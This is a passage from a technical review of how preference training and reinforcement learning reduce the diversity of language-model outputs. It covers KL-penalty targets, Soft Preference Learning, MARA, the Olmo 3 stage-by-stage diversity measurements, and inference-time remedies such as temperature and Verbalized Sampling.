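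Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The formula supports the second view, since lowering β makes the target less diverse and removing the penalty is the extreme case. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty is imprecise. Raising β enough to protect minority preferences also keeps the policy closer to the reference model in every other respect, including its bad answers.

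### Rare correct answers stay rare

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the same target by comparing two responses at a time. Z cancels, which leaves

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used setting.

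If two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the starting model solves a geometry problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 68% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, the target is correct 99.99% of the time. The two methods have shares of about 94% and 6%, which is still a ratio of 15 to 1. Weakening the penalty to encourage exploration therefore doesn't raise the rare method's share of correct answers in the target.

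GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, because they want all good answers to have high probability. It is milder than the failure caused by unequal rewards, since the rare method's share has tripled and the correct answers are as diverse as they were at the start. That may not be enough if the reference model strongly favours one method for reasons unrelated to its merit.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, the target is balanced only at one value of β. In an example by GX-Chen and colleagues, one response has a reward of 0.75, and another has a reward of 1.0 but is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. They are equally likely in the target when

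β = (1.0 − 0.75) / ln(6.7), or about 0.13.

At β = 0.15, the common response is slightly more likely than the better one. At β = 0.1, the better response is nearly twice as likely as the common one, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Another pair of responses would need a different β, so no single β can balance every pair.

### Policies that end up narrower than their target

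With right-or-wrong rewards, the target raises the probability of every correct answer to a given problem by the same factor, so its pass@k is never lower than the starting model's. Yet Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning reduced pass@k at large k, sometimes to below the starting model's level. Training in those cases must therefore have failed to reach the target.

Dymetman explains this by suggesting that the model may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. As β approaches zero, the target approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions. To reproduce this exactly, a language model has to adjust its token probabilities at every point where a correct answer could branch off. Memorising a single correct answer is much easier. When β is small, a slight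 advantage in accuracy outweighs any difference in divergence from the reference model, so training favours whichever reachable policy makes the fewest mistakes, even though that policy may produce only a few different answers.

He demonstrates this on sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses its last token by looking only at the second one, so it can't represent the filtered model. The starting model is correct about 35% of the time. Dymetman trained the policy by gradient ascent, with every quantity calculated exactly:

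| β | Probability of the most likely sequence | Effective number of sequences (exponential of the entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The filtered model has an effective number of about 7.4. A policy of the same limited kind can get much closer to it, but the one that best fits the filtered model by forward KL divergence is correct only 39% of the time. The limited policy therefore can't be highly accurate and also produce all the correct answers.

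However, this limit doesn't explain the collapse to a single sequence. The policy can produce three different sequences without error by choosing any first token and repeating it twice. This mixture is as accurate as always writing 0, 0, 0, and it has a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, so the penalised objective prefers it at every β. Gradient ascent must have overshot it. Dymetman also reports that gradient training collapses at small β when the policy can represent the filtered model, because accuracy affects the updates so strongly early in training. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the path training takes.

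If a small β causes such trouble, developers might use a larger one. Dymetman gives a formula for the β at which the target reaches a chosen accuracy μ, when the starting model has accuracy A:

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ).

For a target accuracy of 90%, β is 0.45 if the model starts at 50% and 0.23 if it starts at 10%, both far above 0.001. But a problem that the starting model solves once in a million attempts needs a β of about 0.06, so a single β will be too weak for some problems or needlessly strong for others.

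### Reversing the KL divergence

The usual penalty, KL(policy ‖ reference), is called reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), has a reputation for preventing collapse, so an obvious idea is to penalise that instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under the forward penalty:

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards still keep their old ratio, since Λ − r is the same for both. The forward penalty therefore does nothing for rare correct answers either.

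With unequal rewards, the two penalties differ greatly. Take two endings that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards that differ by 0.1. The share of the lower-scoring ending is:

| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0.5% |

As β decreases, the weaker ending's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. The slower decline is an advantage, but at β = 0.001 the weaker ending would still be missing from 92% of samples of 16 stories. In the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that with weak penalties or equal rewards, both penalties tend to concentrate the target on one group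 of high-reward responses. The preprint put more emphasis on penalty strength and reward size as the main influences on diversity.

Other researchers give the divergence a larger role. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call it a key but neglected factor in preventing the loss of pass@k in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly fits the policy to its target using the reverse direction of the divergence, which allows the policy to miss parts of the target.

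Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "forward". GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a forward *penalty*, which measures distance from the reference model. They prove that maximising reward under this penalty is not, in general, equivalent to fitting any fixed target in the forward direction. Kruszewski and colleagues use "forward" to describe how the policy is *fitted* to a target. They fit it directly to the filtered model, so they change both the target and the measure of distance from it. As with best-of-N, the direction of fitting matters only when the policy can't match its target exactly, and Dymetman, who is also a co-author of *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argues that real policies usually can't.

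Fitting in the forward direction is practical for right-or-wrong tasks, because drawing answers from the reference model and discarding the wrong ones gives samples from the filtered model. However, hard problems yield few correct answers to learn from. The filtered model also keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, so this approach prevents new losses of diversity but leaves the 15-to-1 ratio between the two geometry methods unchanged.

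### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the penalty but split it in two. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds improbable. The ordinary penalty therefore rewards spread and punishes unfamiliar text, with the same weight β on both. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

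average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref).

The target becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y)/α ).

The same substitution as in DPO turns this target into a loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l:

loss = −log σ( α log( π(w)/π(l) ) − β log( π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) ) ).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. A larger α divides the reward by a larger number, which limits majority amplification. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey in which 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people choose each of four ways to reduce income inequality. If the reference model treats the four answers equally, the targets at β = 0.1 are:

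| α | First answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Doubling α barely changes the first answer's share, and only α = 1 reproduces the survey.

The exponent β/α also flattens the reference model's probabilities. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the 15-to-1 ratio between the geometry methods falls to about 4 to 1, so this method helps rare correct answers. But it also shrinks useful differences in probability. If a garbled sentence is a million times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model, and the reward model scores both the same, the garbled one becomes only a thousand times less likely.

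Slocum and colleagues compare their method to raising the sampling temperature. Their method's target is the DPO target with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled, so α/β acts as a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, and mistakes accumulate. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one such token in a 200-token story rises from 2% to 87%. A temperature for whole responses doesn't change their order from most to least likely, so the best story remains the most likely one.

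In the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and with α/β between 1 and 11. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. Their method gave better trade-offs than DPO with a higher token temperature in all nine combinations. It also beat DPO with three filters that remove unlikely tokens (min-p, top-p and top-k) in six of the nine. Quality fell as α rose, but the outputs never became mostly nonsensical, whereas those produced at high token temperatures did. The best results came from values of α between DPO's and the proportional setting of 1, so representing every preference in proportion lowered quality.

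A second experiment tested mathematical problem solving, with up to 128 attempts per problem. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning with 128 attempts outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher token temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO with 128. It usually did worse on a single attempt because it puts less probability on the most likely solution. The benefit therefore depends on having many attempts and a way to recognise a correct one.

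The trained models were also better calibrated on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, meaning that the probability they gave an answer was closer to its chance of being right. Values of α/β slightly above 1 improved both calibration and accuracy compared with DPO. The drawback is that α is part of the training loss, so a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the model, whereas anyone can change the token temperature when using it.

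### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards and leave the penalty alone. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), tries to make all sufficiently good responses equally likely. For each batch of responses, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ, and count every response with a reward of at least τ as good. Where the range of rewards is unknown, τ can be a high percentile of the rewards in the batch.
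2. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β × [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ], and leave the other rewards unchanged.
4. Train as usual on the new rewards.

The bonus in the third step exactly cancels the reference model's preference among good responses. A good response's target probability is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(new reward/β), which simplifies to π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β). This expression doesn't depend on y, so every good response has the same probability. In the geometry example at β = 0.1, the common method is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rare method's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 15, or 1.27, and each method gets half of the target probability.

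MARA also removes the effect of small differences in reward. With a threshold of 0.8, the bear stories with scores of 1.0 and 0.9 become equally likely, however small β is. Only the threshold then separates good responses from bad ones. This is risky for long texts, whose log-probabilities can differ by 100 or more. At β = 0.1, a difference of 100 adds 10 points to the reward. If the reward model mistakenly scores a strange text above the threshold, MARA gives it a large bonus because its probability is low.

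The method also equalises the probabilities of individual responses, not of plots, and one plot may have far more possible wordings than another. If the stories above the threshold include a thousand versions of one plot and ten of another, the first plot still gets 99% of the target probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2. Either number received a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The target can't explain any run that settled on 2, since that goes against the starting model's ratio, which again suggests that the path of training was the cause. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often.

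They also applied MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules, on two tasks with two quality thresholds each. With MARA, REINVENT found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules, but they were not clearly more varied in structure. The number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59 in one comparison and hardly changed in the others.

The test on open-ended text used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and real user prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method on which their version of MARA was built. A second reward model, which played no part in training, provided an independent measure of quality. The last column counts how many responses to a prompt differed in a meaningful way:

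| Method | Training reward | Independent reward | Distinct n-grams | Embedding diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

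MARA with the forward penalty improved on RLOO in both independent reward and the number of distinct responses, each by about twice the standard error. The comparison did not include an ordinary method with a forward penalty, so some of this gain may come from the penalty rather than the changed rewards. With the reverse penalty, the gains over RLOO were small enough to be noise. Neither version recovered the starting model's embedding diversity, although both used more varied wording.

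## How much diversity is lost in practice, and was it worth keeping?

The calculations so far predict large losses of diversity under strong selection or a weak KL penalty, but real models rarely reach their theoretical targets. To measure the actual loss, researchers sample responses from models before and after training. Kirk and colleagues did this early on with 7-billion-parameter models, comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by PPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) notes that in that comparison, PPO reduced both per-input and across-input diversity in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

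This comparison starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can't show how much diversity the fine-tuning itself removed.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues could measure this because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model after every stage of training. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and conversations on contested topics. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure was the mean embedding distance between the responses, excluding any reasoning before the final answer.

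Two lines of models go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think models reason before they answer. Their fine-tuning data consists of 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Six further models, called RL-Zero, skip the first two stages and train the base model by reinforcement learning alone. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level:

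| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | – |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

In both full lines, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 responses ended up with the diversity of fewer than two unrelated ones. Some tasks lost far more than others, as the mean embedding distances show:

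| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Conversations on contested topics | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Competition geometry | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On the contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether statements in one response imply or contradict those in another. On average, the final Think model's responses still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's responses agreed slightly more often. Embedding distance alone would not show this difference, because it is almost the same for the two models on this task. The contradictions could reflect different viewpoints or inconsistency, and the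 classifier does not distinguish between them.

### What the stages say about ranking weights

Ranking weights alone can't explain these losses. Supervised fine-tuning uses no rejected responses, yet it accounts for nearly all of the diversity lost in the Think line. DPO uses the same loss formula in both lines but removed almost six times as much diversity from Instruct, which had more diversity left at that stage. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points of the base level before reinforcement learning lowered it by 37.

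Supervised fine-tuning can also increase diversity. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, and it raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, though retraining a collapsed model may also have an effect.

Rankings may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models had been through reinforcement learning. If this had already narrowed their outputs, Olmo could have learned the narrowness by imitating them. The Olmo comparison can't separate this from the effect of having only two sources.

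The study also covers only one model family at one size, and it doesn't vary the data independently of everything else. The two lines start from different models, their fine-tuning datasets differ in their sources and in whether they include reasoning, and their DPO data differ too. Other models may lose most of their diversity at another stage. Karouzos and colleagues note that in story writing, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO.

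The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence for reinforcement learning without the earlier stages, even though this training had no KL penalty. Most of these models hardly improved, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. The base model solves 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and the six RL-Zero models solve between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In story writing, a judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time.

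The clearest exception is a version trained on code for longer. The longer training raised single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval from under 2% to 67% and left overall diversity slightly higher than the base model's. But the mean distance among its correct programs was only 0.07, less than Instruct's 0.09. Where reinforcement learning alone taught the model something substantial, its correct answers were about as similar to one another as those of the fully trained models.

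### Fine-tuning towards a varied target

Skobelev and colleagues provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning can move diversity in either direction. They measure collision probability, the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. For a distribution over separate options, this is the sum of the squared probabilities. Dividing the model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate gives 1 if the two are equally diverse and more than 1 if the model is less diverse.

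They first trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups would. Before this training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started closest to 1, but small amounts of training data made it worse, and its ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

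A second experiment used programs that people had submitted to coding contests and measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. Two models initially wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to its target must have nearly the same diversity. If p is the target distribution and q the model's, their collision probabilities C satisfy

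|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

Suppose people write the two endings of the bear story equally often and the model writes them 90% and 10% of the time. The collision probabilities are 0.5 and 0.82, a gap of 0.32. The divergence is 0.511 nats, so the bound on the gap is 0.71. For long texts, the bound is usually uninformative because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token story. The bound is then 2.2, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

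These results support the idea that fine-tuning passes on the diversity of its data, whether high or low. They don't show that this diversity would survive later preference training. In Olmo's Instruct line, fine-tuning restored 24 points, and DPO removed 23 soon after.

### Did training remove only bad answers?

Some of the base model's diversity may not have been worth keeping. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss consists of two improvements: trained models leave out unhelpful material and combine several views in one longer answer.

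One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones from online forums and other sources, drawing five responses to each. On the controversial questions, the average similarity of the responses, measured by shared words, rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Average length rose from 37 words to 412, and helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. Base-model responses containing information missing from the chat model's answer usually had low helpfulness scores. The base model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chat model mostly presented both sides.

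Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different views appear in different responses, to Overton pluralism, in which one response covers the range of reasonable views. The shift is an improvement for someone who asks a contested question once. But it lowers diversity scores that are based on comparing separate responses, because five balanced essays resemble each other more than three answers of yes and two of no.

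Prompting a base model to behave like an assistant also reduces diversity, even without any training. Lake and colleagues put three example answers and instructions to be helpful in the base model's prompt. On the open-ended questions, this raised similarity from 0.11 to 0.24, more than half of the way to the chat model's 0.34.

The argument works less well for other tasks. A writer can't fit ten plots into one bear story the way an essay can cover two sides of a debate. Lake and colleagues also drew their evidence from question answering with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they used GPT-4 to judge which missing information was useful. If its judgments are biased toward conventional answers, they will understate the loss.

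Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that meet a quality threshold. In the simplest version, it is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 32 programs, and eight of them run and do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If preference training raises the number that run to 24, but those 24 do only 12 different things, the score rises to 0.375 even though half of the working programs are now duplicates.

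Shypula and colleagues compared Llama models at different stages of training on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. Preference-trained models had higher effective diversity than models with supervised fine-tuning alone, in both code and stories. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates, so their gain in code came from producing more valid programs.

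However, the result depends partly on how the measure weighs quality against diversity. For most comparisons, Shypula and colleagues use a version based on pairs of programs, which counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. If 16 of 32 programs do the same thing and the other 16 crash, the score is 0.52, although there is only one distinct working program. For stories, they multiply the difference between two stories by both stories' quality scores. If both scores rise from 0.5 to 0.9, their product more than triples, so the stories could become over two thirds less varied without lowering the final score.

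Which figure matters depends on how people use the model. A user who takes a few outputs without checking them benefits from a higher share of valid ones. Someone who can generate many outputs and automatically discard failures cares more about variety among the valid ones, and preference training reduced that variety.

### Narrowing among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues score diversity on six Olmo tasks, both for all responses and for correct ones alone, which separates real narrowing from the removal of errors. On GSM8K, the distance over all responses falls by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct responses it falls by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the total loss is therefore real narrowing, and removing errors accounts for the rest.

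They report that real narrowing makes up 83% of the loss on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as length limits, 57% to 64% on the three mathematics benchmarks, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and under 10% on HumanEval. The exact shares are uncertain, since repeating the GSM8K calculation with the published averages for the final Think and Instruct models gives 60% to 71% for mathematics and 62% to 65% for MBPP. In both calculations, IFEval has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest.

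The HumanEval figure also rests on little data. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems (about 23) at least once in 16 attempts, and measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two of them. It is therefore too early to call the loss of diversity on programming tasks mere quality control. The base model's few correct answers probably also came from easier problems, which makes the comparison less fair on any of these tasks.

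In mathematics, diversity fell, but the base model had little to begin with. Its correct GSM8K answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7, compared with about 1.3 for Think. With 16 attempts, the final Think and Instruct models solved about as many GSM8K problems as the base model (around 95%) and more geometry problems (60% and 63%, compared with 50%). Among the benchmarks with pass@16 scores, the clearest fall was from 29% to about 19% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The base model might still do better than the final models with more attempts, as some of the studies cited in the last section found.

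Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect ones. The Vendi score for story writing fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. This is an obvious improvement for someone who wants one good story about a bear, though a teacher whose students all request one will get better stories that are much more alike.

### Majority voting

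Similar answers also reduce the benefit of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to Think's near-identical correct answers. Think also had little room to improve, since it already solved 93% of problems on the first attempt and about 95% at least once in 16.

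A comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On an algebra benchmark, Think with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% of problems. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as diverse, and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. The diversity of correct solutions can't cause this gain directly, because they all count as votes for the same answer. It more likely indicates that the attempts depend less on one another, so the wrong answers are spread out and the right one gets the most votes.

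Majority voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 1.4 points for the base model and 1.7 points for Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that collapse amplifies errors when a model's most common answer is wrong. That is true in principle, but most of the loss here seems to come from misconceptions the base model already had, since voting hurt it almost as much as Think.

Losing diversity can also slow later training. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to make models sample more varied solutions, points out that a policy learns little new from reinforcement learning once its attempts are variants of one solution.

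### Higher temperature and conformative decoding

If diversity is useful for a task, users would like to recover it without retraining the model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference, when the model is used, can't do this alone. The simplest such change is raising the temperature.

Temperature can restore an option that training has made somewhat less likely, but it works poorly for options that training has almost eliminated. In the last section, a preference held by 80% of raters became odds of about a million to one at β = 0.1. Restoring the original odds of 4 to 1 would take a temperature of 10 for whole responses. A temperature that high would produce nonsense if applied to every token. Shypula and colleagues find that effective diversity falls when the temperature is too low and also when it is too high, because few outputs are valid at high temperatures.

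Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of temperature only on the Olmo base model. Its mean embedding distance was 0.32 with their settings and 0.37 with the recommended ones, which use a temperature of 1 but also cut off more of the unlikely tokens. This increase of about 14% is small compared with the gap between the base model and the trained models, whose average distances are 0.12 and 0.11. This suggests their choice of temperature doesn't explain the collapse, but the test doesn't show how the trained models respond to higher temperatures.

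Conformative decoding draws on the base model instead. At each token, it uses the trained model to narrow the candidates to acceptable ones, then shifts the choice among them towards the base model's. The aim is to recover some of the base model's variety while keeping the output appropriate. *Mind the Gap* reports statistically significant but modest gains in diversity for most of the models tested, with no loss on its quality measure. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, as its diversity rose across prompts but fell on one measure within prompts. Allowing more candidate tokens increased diversity further but lowered quality. The method also requires the base model and its token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

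### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their work on typicality bias, changes only the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. A program then samples one of the five according to those probabilities. A model that nearly always produces the same joke when asked for one has to write four others when asked for five, and the earlier jokes are in its context as it writes the later ones.

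The list seems to matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. The table shows how much of the set of possible answers each prompt covered when models could give up to 100:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
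| List all answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities to the plain request helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. The original prompt did worse than the plain request for both models. These results show that trained models can still produce many answers they would rarely give first. They don't show that Verbalized Sampling is worse than drawing separate responses, since all three prompts ask for lists.

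However, a list has a practical limit because the model handles each request without access to what it has told other people. If thirty students each get a bear story drawn at random from the same five plots, every plot will appear about six times.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, add a memory to deal with this problem. They study the names in stories because language models reuse a few, such as Elara and Elias, very often. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A program multiplies each set's probability by exp(−λs), where s measures how often its names have appeared before and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It then draws a set at random in proportion to the results.

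In tests with 20 models, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The placeholders and Verbalized Sampling accounted for most of this, reducing repetition by 89% without the memory. A list of banned names worked much less well. The models started overusing other names, and the share of names found in real civil registers fell by more than half, whereas with the memory it stayed close to its original level.

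This is strong evidence that prompting and simple bookkeeping can restore one kind of variety with little loss of quality. But names are easy to replace without changing anything else in a story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for plots or other elements.

### What changes at inference can and can't recover

The Olmo paper's conclusion that inference alone can't fix the loss is therefore too broad. The only change to inference it tested on the trained models was switching off Think's reasoning by filling in an empty reasoning section before the answer. This reduced accuracy on mathematics by 18 to 32 points but hardly changed diversity on most tasks, from which the paper concludes that the collapse lies in the weights and not in the reasoning format. Mozo Quesada and colleagues similarly found that turning on reasoning left the pattern of repeated names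 unchanged.

Even in this test, summarisation was an exception. The distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and for one set of news articles it more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.22. These figures come from the detailed results of Karouzos and colleagues, although they write that diversity did not recover on any task. Quality fell sharply at the same time. The share of summaries that a judge preferred to a reference summary dropped from 38% to 13% for the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for the news articles, so some of the regained diversity probably came from bad summaries.

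Prompting can only elicit responses that a model can still produce, and strong training can damage this ability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. They tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF. The models soon chose the favoured side by default. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the other side. In DPO and RLHF, weaker regularisation towards the starting model made this worse.

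In most failures, the models could no longer recognise which of the two answers matched the requested view, rather than refusing to follow the instruction. Some could still argue for that view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, but this ability later declined too. Such a model can't reliably offer both views, however well the prompt is written.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, so ordinary models, whose training combines many goals, may lose less. Further fine-tuning on questions solely about which answer expressed which view restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions, and the models mostly kept their default preference.

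## What happens when weight moves between good and bad responses?

Several things changed at once between the stages of Olmo's training. A more direct test of the weights is to train the same model on the same prompts and change only how strongly training raises the probability of good responses and lowers the probability of bad ones. Most of these tests use math or programming problems and some form of GRPO.

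### How GRPO weights a group of responses

GRPO draws a group of responses to one prompt and gives each response the weight

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The two correct responses add up to +3.46 and the six wrong ones to −3.46, so the weights balance. If the model had been right seven times, each correct response would get only +0.38, and the single wrong one would get −2.65. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

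Right-or-wrong rewards amount to a ranking with two levels, in which all correct responses tie. Experiments with such rewards therefore test the balance between good and bad responses, but not what happens when the best of several good responses gets most of the weight.

With graded rewards, GRPO does give good responses different weights. The four bear stories with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 1.05, 0.77, −0.35 and −1.47, in the same proportions as the softmax loss with targets proportional to the labels. The sign of each weight depends on the other scores in the group, so training makes the story that scored 0.5 less likely here, but would make it more likely if the other three had scored 0.1.

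*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) creates more score levels by grouping several questions into a bundle and adding up the results. A bundle of five questions can score anything from 0 to 5. The method gives more weight to the lowest-scoring bundles, and the paper reports better results than GRPO on both single and repeated attempts.

### Training on only good or only bad responses

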